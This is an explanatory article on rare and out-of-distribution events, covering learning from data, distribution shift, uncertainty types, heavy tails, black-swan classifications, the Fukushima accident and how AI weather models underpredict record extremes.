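# Rare and unexpected events in AI systems and in planning under uncertainty

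## What makes an event rare or unexpected for a system that learns from data?

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A spam filter, for instance, is built from many emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input, such as a new email, and returns an answer. Models now forecast the weather, write text and drive taxis, and they usually work well on cases that resemble their examples. Rare and unexpected events are cases with few or no examples, such as a flood higher than any on record, a road sign that appears in two photographs out of a million, or an animal that is in none of the example pictures. People who plan from past experience have much the same difficulty with such events.

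### Training on the average

The standard account of learning from examples, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set it out, begins with a loss function, a rule that puts a cost on each answer. The simplest one charges 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model *f* is then its average loss over all the cases that the world might produce, with each kind of case counted as often as it occurs:

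R(*f*) = E[ loss(*f*(X), Y) ]

Here X is the input, Y the correct answer, and E the average. Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody knows the true frequencies. Developers instead compute the average loss on their *n* training examples and train the model to make that number small. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure, in which the computer works out which small change to the model's internal numbers would lower the average loss, makes the change, and repeats.

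A low average loss on the examples is a guide to future cases only if the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and future cases come from the same one. This training distribution is the pattern of cases, with their frequencies, that produced the training data. If the assumption holds, the average loss on a large enough set of examples comes close to the true risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think the assumption is safe for handwritten digits collected from many people but badly wrong for drug discovery, where chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds do not represent compounds in general.

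Even where the assumption holds perfectly, the average gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose a hazard appears in 1 of every 100,000 inputs and a model fails on it every time. Its accuracy drops by 0.001 percentage points, say from 99% to 98.999%. A change that fixed two ordinary mistakes per 100,000 inputs but made the model fail on the hazard would still raise accuracy.

In *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, a study of how mobile networks might survive disasters, Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) proved that as the probability of an event goes to zero, its contribution to the expected loss goes to zero in proportion, whichever loss function the designer has chosen. Training to minimize expected loss therefore gives little weight to errors on very rare events, though a model may still handle such an event correctly if the right response follows from common cases. A designer could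 offset the small probability by weighting errors on the rare event much more heavily, but this requires examples of the event, and the training data may contain none. If an event has a frequency of 1 in 100,000, a random set of 100,000 examples has a 37% probability of not including it.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a medical classifier's results for separate groups of patients. Among men with a high body mass index, its accuracy was 0.89, but its sensitivity (the share of true cases it caught) was only 0.10. It correctly cleared 0.95 of the healthy patients. Together, these figures imply that only about 7% of the group had the condition, so a program that always answered "healthy" would have been more accurate.

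Rare cases matter more together than individually. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models real data as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. A data set of *n* examples will contain some subpopulations exactly once and miss others entirely, and together these make up enough of the distribution that ignoring them raises the average error substantially. Training therefore rewards a model for handling rare cases as a class, but hardly at all for handling any particular one. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) argues that a learner may need far fewer rare examples than typical ones, so even a few can help. In its example of a face detector, the typical images eliminate most of the wrong candidate models, and the rare images only have to rule out the rest.

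### Rare, or outside the distribution

The important distinction is whether the training data contains any examples of the event. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. An unusual European sign that appears in a handful of training images is rare but represented, and the model has too few examples to learn it well. A Chinese sign is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the training distribution would never, or almost never, produce it. Developers can give the images of the European sign extra weight or photograph more of the same sign. They have no images of the Chinese sign to weight, and must first realise that a car might encounter one.

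Usage varies. Hodge and colleagues themselves count the unusual European sign as OOD with respect to the model because the model has not captured it. The narrower usage is more helpful here because the remedies differ. The line also depends partly on how much data there is. A one-in-a-million event will appear about a thousand times in a billion examples, but almost certainly not at all in ten thousand.

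In driving, safety-critical events are scarce and involve very many variables, and these two problems compound each other. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) calls this combination the "curse of rarity". Speed, light, weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby can combine in so many ways that most dangerous combinations are individually rare, and many will be missing from any record.

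### How the distribution can shift

An input can also be unfamiliar because the world has changed since the developers collected their data, or because someone is using the system in a different place. A difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases in use is called a distribution shift. There are four main kinds, and each violates a different part of the assumption that the two distributions are the same.

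In a covariate shift, the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, so a perfect model would still be correct. A real model has learned the relation between inputs and answers only where it had data, and may have learned it badly even there. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass and then tested on a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. If grass had helped to separate dogs from other animals in the training data, minimising the average error would have encouraged the model to rely on it.

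Class frequencies can also change while each class looks the same as before. Influenza, for example, is uncommon at a clinic in summer and common in winter, but its symptoms are the same. Such a change can make a classifier's probabilities wrong because, as Duarte and colleagues point out, they incorporate the class frequencies of its training data. Suppose 1% of patients in the training data have influenza, and the model gives a new patient a 50% probability of having it based on their symptoms. If that probability is correct, the symptoms are 99 times more likely with influenza than without it. When 20% of patients have influenza, the same symptoms imply a probability of 96%. The model will still output 50% unless someone who knows both frequencies corrects it using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence.

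A concept shift changes the relationship between the input and the correct answer. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from the time of day, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Once many houses have solar panels, demand on the grid during a hot afternoon may be much lower than it used to be. Because the inputs still look ordinary, this kind of shift is hard to notice from them alone.

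Finally, new classes can appear. A classifier whose only possible answers are "cat" and "dog" will label a fox as one of the two.

The terms are used inconsistently. "Label shift" usually refers to changed class frequencies, but Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with the arrival of a new class, while Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both new classes and changed relations. Real cases also involve more than one kind of change. A car built for American roads and imported to Britain encounters different vehicles, weather and road layouts (changed inputs), and the correct side of the road is now the left instead of the right (a changed relation).

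### Chance and lack of knowledge

A model can be uncertain about a case because the case is unfamiliar or because the answer is a matter of chance. Researchers call the second kind aleatoric uncertainty. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate it with the task of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule based on height alone will be wrong about at least 40% of them, and even a million more height measurements will not lower that error rate. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. A model trained on only three people who are 1.70 metres tall has a poor estimate of the percentage who are men, and a larger sample would improve it.

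The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as a second measurement besides height would in this example. According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), the aleatoric uncertainty of a coin toss becomes epistemic once someone knows the coin's exact physical state. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the distinction, as machine-learning researchers use it, contradicts itself.

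Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with enough data. For rare events, the most damaging criticism of this definition concerns the word "data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple case where more data does not help. Inputs come from two regions. In the first, every answer is a fresh flip of a fair coin. In the second, the answer is always the same and was set at the outset by a single hidden coin flip. All the training data come from the first region. Someone who knew the result of the hidden flip would have no uncertainty about the second region, so the uncertainty there is entirely epistemic. One example from the second region would remove it, but a billion more from the first would leave it at one bit (a fifty-fifty guess).

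Young also analyzed a noisier version in which a small fraction of the training data does come from the second region. With *n* examples, the uncertainty hardly falls unless that fraction is at least about 1/*n*. Collecting more of the same data is therefore a very slow way to learn about rare events, and it doesn't help with events that the collection process cannot reach.

### Thin and heavy tails

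Many hazards vary in size as well as in whether they occur. Floods differ in height, accidents in cost, and epidemics in the number of deaths. How often very large sizes occur depends on the tail, or far end, of the distribution of sizes.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. Its spread is measured in standard deviations, and about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The probability of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 740. At five it is about 3 in 10 million, and at six it is about 1 in a billion, less than a millionth of the probability at three.

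A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are far more likely than under the bell curve. The standard example is a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*^α, where α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, doubling the size always divides the probability by four, so a loss above 2 billion is a quarter as likely as a loss above 1 billion, and a loss above 4 billion is a quarter as likely as one above 2 billion.

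Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares height, which is thin-tailed, with wealth, which is heavy-tailed. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, because large totals of a thin-tailed quantity come from several moderately unusual values together. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000, because a large total of a heavy-tailed quantity usually comes from a single enormous value.

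Taleb notes that as the tail of a distribution grows heavier, more of its values fall close to the mean, and that in financial markets between 75% and 95% of values lie within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. A long calm record is therefore weak evidence that a hazard is mild. It is also a poor basis for estimating the average, because the events that largely determine the average are the ones most likely to be missing from the record. Choosing the right distribution from such a record is also hard.

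### Expected loss

The expected loss from a single event is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss it causes. A fault that occurs once in 100 uses and costs $1,000 has an expected loss of $10 per use. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses and costs $10 million has an expected loss of $100 per use, ten times as much, although it is a thousand times rarer.

When the size can vary, one has to add up this product over every possible size. Taleb warns against the common shortcut of multiplying the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold by the loss at the threshold. Under the bell curve the error is small, because most values beyond a high threshold are only slightly above it. Under a power law with exponent 2, the average loss among those that exceed the threshold is twice the threshold, so the shortcut misses half of the expected loss from such events. The error grows as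 the exponent falls, and at an exponent of 1 or below the average loss is infinite.

If losses follow a simple power law with exponent α, the largest fraction *p* of events accounts for a share *p*^(1−1/α) of the total expected loss. With an exponent of 2, the largest 1 in 100,000 events account for about 0.3% of the loss, roughly 300 times their share by number. Taleb associates an exponent of 1.13 with the "80/20" pattern, where a fifth of the cases make up about four fifths of the total. At that exponent, the largest 1 in 100,000 events account for about 27% of the expected loss, but a model that failed on all of them would lose only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

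## How are surprises classified?

Most classifications of surprise sort events by what people knew or believed beforehand, because this largely determines what they could have done and because frequency and size do not fully describe a surprise. For example, engineers expect a once-in-a-century flood and build for it, but an ordinary event can surprise somebody who has never heard of it.

### Unknown probabilities and unknown possibilities

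In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. People face risk when they can give each outcome a numerical probability, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases, and uncertainty when they have no sound basis for a number. One of Knight's examples of risk was a champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst and treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A company that launches the first product of its kind has no record of similar cases to use. Managers can insure against a risk or budget for it, but under uncertainty they have to rely on judgement and reserves.

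People may not know everything that could happen, as well as not knowing how likely each event is. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, popularized the distinction between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" at a news briefing in 2002, though engineers already knew it in the 1950s. A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that people are aware of, such as the date of a region's next large earthquake. An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody concerned has thought of. Managers can assign somebody to study a known unknown, but they can prepare for unknown unknowns only by searching more widely or building in general protection, such as spare capacity.

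Someone can be aware of a gap in their knowledge without having thought of everything that might fill it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde illustrate this with roulette in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. A European wheel has pockets numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel also has a 00. A novice who has seen only European wheels may sit down at an American table without ever imagining 00. A more experienced player may have heard of 00 but rule it out because they wrongly believe the wheel is European. Both would be surprised if 00 came up. The experienced player could have avoided the error by checking the wheel. The novice had no belief to check and needed to hear about 00 from somebody who knew more.

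### Black swans, grey swans and dragon kings

Europeans assumed that all swans were white until a Dutch traveller found black ones in Australia. Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) uses the bird's name for events with three features. A black swan lies outside normal expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility", it has an extreme impact, and afterwards people construct explanations that make it look predictable. Such explanations can mislead managers into preparing for a repeat of the last disaster and thinking they are ready for the next one. Taleb advises spending less effort on prediction and more on making sure that a large shock, whatever its source, would not be ruinous.

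A grey swan, also Taleb's term, is a rare, extreme event that fits a known pattern. If stock-market losses follow a power law, a crash larger than any on record would be a grey swan. Nobody could predict its date, but an investor who used the right heavy-tailed distribution would have allowed for it.

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, proposed the term dragon king in 2009 for an extreme case too large to fit the power law that the smaller cases follow. Paris is one of his examples, because French city sizes roughly follow a power law and Paris is far larger than that law predicts. Sornette argues that a dragon king has its own cause, such as the feedback that makes a financial bubble grow ever faster, and that this cause may give measurable warning. If so, managers should watch for the feedback and try to interrupt it. However, the evidence for a separate cause is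 often weak. Heavy-tailed distributions sometimes produce an isolated enormous value by chance, so a single outlier does not show that it had a separate cause.

### Surprises relative to somebody's knowledge

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan more broadly, as an extreme event that is surprising relative to a person's knowledge or beliefs. Aven includes three types: unknown unknowns; "unknown knowns", which others knew about but the people in charge did not; and events that people had identified but considered too improbable to occur. Aven separates them because they require different measures.

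For unknown unknowns, the measures are research and resilience, the ability to absorb shocks that nobody has specified. For unknown knowns, the main task is to get knowledge to the people who need it. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide for offshore companies to which Aven was a key contributor, describes a typical case. Staff on an installation noticed that a valve was sweating, assessed the risk, and decided it could be replaced at a later shutdown. The liquid was hot, salty water, which corroded the valve's bolts until they broke and let out oil and gas. Specialists elsewhere in the company knew this kind of corrosion well, and two of four bolts had already broken the same way on the same platform. Nobody had made sure that this experience reached the people who assessed the valve.

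Whether an event can be dismissed as too improbable depends partly on the strength of the knowledge behind the probability. A person may give a probability of 50% both to heads on a familiar coin and to a terrorist attack, but the evidence for the coin is far stronger. The guide therefore proposes that companies stop accepting risks merely because their calculated probability falls below a limit. Companies should accept a risk slightly or moderately below the limit only if the knowledge is strong, and may accept one far below it unless the knowledge is weak. Even wide agreement among experts can rest on poor evidence. Until around 1960, experts believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments seemed to confirm this, but they used too little gas.

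On this definition, the same accident can be a black swan for one person and not for another. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year on each offshore installation. Across 100 installations, the chance is about 1 in 100 a year, or nearly 10% in a decade. A regulator for the whole industry should not be very surprised by such an accident, but the crew of the installation where it happens will be.

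### The dispute over the term

Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, objected that Aven's definition is too wide. They would keep "black swan" for unknown unknowns, and they used cases to argue that the wider meaning misleads managers and is counterproductive. In the corroded bolts example, the leak was close to a black swan under the wide definition (the guide calls such events "near-miss" black swans), although the company had the relevant knowledge and had failed to use it. Using the term for such a leak can suggest that it was unforeseeable and hide an ordinary failure of communication.

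The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association disagrees with that conclusion. Its guide states that calling an event unthinkable is no excuse for doing nothing, since managers can learn more and strengthen their defences against all three types. The two sides agree on much, and Aven's types are useful whatever they are called. But grouping them under one dramatic name invites the misuse that Haugen and Vinnem fear.

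In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, Paté-Cornell (2012) writes that industry and governments have commonly used both metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before doing anything about the risk. Paté-Cornell also argues that black swans represent epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge), while perfect storms represent aleatoric uncertainty (chance). The original perfect storm formed in the Atlantic when a storm from the United States met a cold front and the remains of a tropical storm. Meteorologists understood all three, and only the combination was rare. Engineers can plan for hazards of this sort by estimating how often waves of a given height will occur and choosing how strong to make an offshore platform.

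Some rare combinations are not perfect storms in this sense. In the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the crew misread a pressure test and missed signs that fluid was entering the well, a system for diverting gas was overwhelmed, and a valve that should have sealed the well failed. If four such failures were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all four occurring together would be 1 in 100 million. But a single cause, such as haste or poor maintenance, can make several failures more likely at once, and nobody had the data to estimate by how much. Paté-Cornell recommends looking for precursors and near misses, reinforcing the system, planning the response in advance, and checking whether an organisation's incentives encourage errors.

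### Situational and fundamental surprise

Zvi Lanir's study of the 1973 war, in which Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, classifies surprises by what people have to revise afterwards. A situational surprise shows that a particular prediction was wrong but leaves their basic ideas intact, while a fundamental surprise shows that those ideas were wrong too. Shapira's *Early Warning Revisited* reports that Lanir thought the 1973 surprise was fundamental because Israel had misjudged its own military and social strength as well as the time and place of the attack.

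Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, defines a situational surprise as one that comes from a known threat that seemed improbable at the time, and a fundamental surprise as a scenario that nobody had considered possible. These definitions can conflict with Lanir's. Israeli intelligence had considered an attack in 1973 and thought it improbable, so the attack was situational by Bar's definition but fundamental by Lanir's.

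After a situational surprise, managers can improve their forecasts and warnings. A fundamental surprise requires them to change their assumptions, and organisations often resist this. Woods, Dekker and colleagues warn that organisations may deny any need to change, or blame local factors. They describe people who noticed a fire at a site overseas but considered it irrelevant until they had a fire of their own. Wears et al. (2013), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, studied an incident that involved both kinds of surprise. People first explained it as a component failure, which made the hidden hazards harder to recognise.

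### Classifications for AI agents

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the SAIL-ON programme from 2019 to 2023 to develop AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions) that could handle sudden changes. According to *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a set of physics puzzles from the programme, SAIL-ON researchers counted a situation as novel if it violated an assumption in the agent's model of the world. They sorted novelties into eight types. The chess examples below come from *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), and the smart-home examples come from *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025), in which agents had to work out from sensor readings what a resident was doing.

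| What changes | Chess | Smart home |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | Extra sensors start working |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | The readings jump to a later time of year |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Some or all of the data come from a different resident |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | The sensors in one room stop working |
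| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the agent one of its own | Visitors arrive |
| Environment, or rules | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | A fall in temperature triggers motion sensors |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | Extra events imitate the resident leaving home |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | Daily activities run up to ten times faster |

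Each trial began with ordinary cases, and at some point the testers introduced a change without telling the agent. Separate teams designed the agents and the changes, so the agents' designers could not prepare for a particular change. The main measure of recovery was the agent's performance after the change divided by a standard agent's performance before it. The standard agent had no special means of handling novelty.

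Most agents did worse at first. Their later recovery did not depend directly on how accurately they had detected the change, and identifying its type did not help them much. Some agents that did not try to adapt still performed well because their methods did not rely on the detail that had changed. Holder and colleagues found no clear way to predict how difficult a novelty would be, and they report that people still outperformed the agents on NovPhy's puzzles. The eight types are therefore more useful to testers, as a checklist of changes to try, than to an agent that has to choose a response.

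In the smart-home test, Holder, Eaves and colleagues' agent did better than a state-of-the-art method on all eight types. The test also showed that an obvious change can be harmless. When extra sensors began to work, an agent could ignore them without performing worse.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines novelty as a difference between two environments. It separates changes in how the world works from changes in which situations arise. This definition makes it possible to compare agents with different training fairly. If novelty instead meant a difference from an agent's own experience, those agents could not face the same novelty. However, the definition does not show how well prepared a particular agent is.

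Later experiments also found large differences between agents. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested strategies that could not adapt. They tested 30 strategies for a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal under 20 new scoring tables, and 10 poker strategies under 5 rule changes. Some strategies held up well, but others did much worse after apparently minor rule changes.

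*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on tasks they carried out by typing commands into a computer. The researchers then changed the computer to block a strategy that had worked, for example by making a folder read-only. On one set of 140 tasks, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the models about the change recovered about 72% of the loss. Models that noticed a change did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Because the researchers chose changes that would defeat a successful strategy, these figures do not measure how often ordinary software changes cause failures.

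### The Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and the cores of three reactors melted. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association classes the disaster as the type of black swan that people had judged too improbable to expect, since tsunamis of that size had happened before but planners thought another very unlikely. The earlier tsunamis count against the label under Taleb's definition because they pointed to the possibility, so "grey swan" fits better. Haugen and Vinnem's narrow definition excludes the accident for the same reason. The height of the next great tsunami was a known unknown in Rumsfeld's terms and probably closer to uncertainty than to risk in Knight's, because a few past tsunamis are a weak basis for a probability. Calling the event a dragon king would require evidence of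 a special cause, because size alone is not enough.

Shrader-Frechette (2011), in *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events*, also denies that the accident was a black swan, but argues from how often reactor cores melt, whatever the cause. The US regulator had predicted one core melt per 1,000 years for the country's 104 reactors, which would mean about one per 250 years for the 442 reactors worldwide. Shrader-Frechette counts at least 26 accidental core melts in roughly 50 years and divides 26 by 442 to get a probability of about 6% per reactor. Shrader-Frechette attributes the low official figures to the use of the industry's subjective judgements instead of the available record of accidents.

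That 6% is not a sound estimate. The 26 melts include eight on Soviet submarines and others in experimental reactors, which are not among the 442. Shrader-Frechette replies that ownership is irrelevant because reactor designs are standardised, but that is hardly true of submarine reactors. The count also includes the three melts at Fukushima, so nobody could have used it to predict them. Even so, the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 had already shown that a core melt at a power station was a real possibility.

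Shrader-Frechette also lists warnings. Engineers had said for years that the reactors they had designed were outdated and more prone to accidents than newer designs. Two weeks before the disaster, the operator admitted failing to inspect 33 pieces of cooling equipment. Paté-Cornell wants managers to act on signals like these, although none of them warned of a tsunami. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission called the disaster "unpredictable", which is the kind of excuse that Paté-Cornell criticises.

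The surprise was situational by Bar's definition, because planners knew of the threat but thought it improbable. It may still have been fundamental in Lanir's sense for people who had believed such plants were safe. The wave would probably fall under "events" in SAIL-ON's hierarchy, but Holder, Eaves and colleagues use "novelty" only for lasting changes and call an isolated deviation an anomaly.

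Much of the disagreement about Fukushima comes from which event people choose to classify. The power station's planners considered a tsunami of that height there very improbable. A core melt somewhere in the world was much more likely. Even at the official rate of one per 250 years, the probability of at least one core melt in 50 years was about 18%.

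## What does a trained model do when an event exceeds everything in its data?

A trained model returns an answer to any correctly formatted input, even one that barely resembles its training data. The model's design and training determine the answer. Weather forecasting offers some of the best evidence on how good such answers are, because record-breaking weather occurs every year and researchers can compare AI models with physics-based models.

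### How neural networks behave beyond their data

Most AI weather models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the weights. Many different settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well but can produce very different outputs where there are no examples. Far from the data, the network's behaviour therefore depends on side effects of its design and of the training procedure.

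One common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero if its total is negative and the total itself otherwise. With one input *x* and one layer of such units, the network computes

*f*(*x*) = *c* + *a*₁ max(0, *w*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *a*₂ max(0, *w*₂*x* + *b*₂) + …

Each unit puts one bend in the graph, at the point where its total crosses zero. The graph is straight between bends and after the last one. Suppose a network has learned *y* = *x*² from examples between 0 and 10, and its last bend is close to 10. Beyond that bend, its graph will have a slope of about 20, so at *x* = 20 the network will return about 300 instead of 400. Xu and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021) that ReLU networks soon become almost linear in any direction away from their training data. These networks extrapolate well only if the true relation is also close to linear there.

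In other networks, the outputs level off as inputs grow. Some units have a maximum output, and many designs rescale the network's internal values so that a larger input does not produce a larger internal signal. *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang et al., 2024) found that as inputs became less familiar, the outputs often approached a single constant. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average of the training answers. The paper attributes this to the features that a network learns to detect. Unfamiliar inputs activate them only weakly, which leaves mostly constant terms such as *c*. A forecast that drifted toward a constant in this way would make an unprecedented event look ordinary.

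A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between the scores. If the scores change linearly with the input, *d* usually keeps growing with distance from the data. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that scaling up an input without limit brings a ReLU classifier towards complete confidence in almost every direction, so a high probability does not guarantee that an input is familiar. Kang and colleagues studied more realistic changes, such as altered photographs, which is partly why they found that predictions drifted towards typical answers instead.

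These papers describe tendencies of networks in general. Later work has tested weather models on real extremes and found causes of error other than a failure to extrapolate.

### Record-breaking weather in 2020

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, is instead computed by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which do not change when a temperature passes the local record.

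Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The 244,450 grid cells they used covered all land outside the Antarctic region. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record, so a very warm January day could set a heat record even if it was cooler than an ordinary July day. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, because a single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

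Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models did better than HRES on wind at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days.

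The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts during records were too mild. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate extreme heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so running several of them would be a weak safeguard. The results were similar for 2018, for other times of day, and for operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

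### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme can be misleading. Somebody who predicted a record every day would look excellent on the days when records were set, and nobody would count the false alarms. Such scoring rewards exaggeration and penalises honest forecasts, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

Forecasts of record events can be too low on average even when they are based on the exact probabilities. This matters especially for models trained to minimise squared error, as many AI weather models are, because the forecast that minimises squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given everything known today, Friday's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The ideal forecast is 38°C. When the temperature passes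 40°C, it averages about 41.1°C, so the forecast is on average 3.1°C too low. The average error grows almost linearly with the threshold, to 3.9°C when the temperature passes 41°C and 4.7°C when it passes 42°C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result and concludes that growing underprediction is not in itself evidence that a model's forecasts are capped.

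Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the problem and also reported errors over all weather. To account for false alarms, they compared precision (the share of forecast records that were real) and recall (the share of real records that were forecast). They then scored only the cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, a selection that does not depend on what happened later. HRES did better on both precision and recall and in the last test.

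These answers are less convincing because the reference datasets differ on which records were broken. Zhang and colleagues scored the standard AI models against ERA5, but scored HRES and the operational AI models against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. ERA5 showed 7,754 cases of record heat and the operational analysis showed 4,102, but only 2,548 cases appeared in both. In cases where GraphCast and HRES had both forecast record heat two days ahead, the typical error against ERA5 was 1.07°C for GraphCast and 1.31°C for HRES. Against the operational analysis, it was 1.09°C for GraphCast and 0.90°C for HRES. The ranking for heat therefore depended on the reference, but for observed wind records HRES had the smallest errors with either one.

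An AI forecast that is too mild can still contain useful information about a coming record. If a model's forecasts of 38°C have often preceded temperatures of 41°C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model and scored all cases, including those without a record. GraphCast then beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. They fitted the correction to the same 2020 data that they scored, so the result measures potential accuracy. In a parallel test on 2022 records, HRES still did best at short lead times.

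### Removing the strongest storms

A more direct way to test extrapolation is to change only the training data, keeping the model and scoring the same. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. They use "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data.

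Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to 5, and stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at the centre. The researchers removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which took out roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. Because this removed a quarter of the data, they also trained a control version with a quarter of the samples removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

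The control performed about as well as a model trained on all the data. The version trained without strong storms predicted that the pressure would barely fall below 980 hPa. When the researchers started it from a storm stronger than any it had trained on, it forecast that the storm would weaken. This resembles the drift towards typical answers in the earlier theory. People relying on such a forecast would be warned of a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming. This version scored about the same as the others on global weather and cyclone paths, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

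The altered training data still included low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often reach them, but these examples did not help the model. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive storms at higher latitudes, and wind relates to pressure differently in the two types. The model therefore needed examples of a similar physical process, not just extreme values of one variable.

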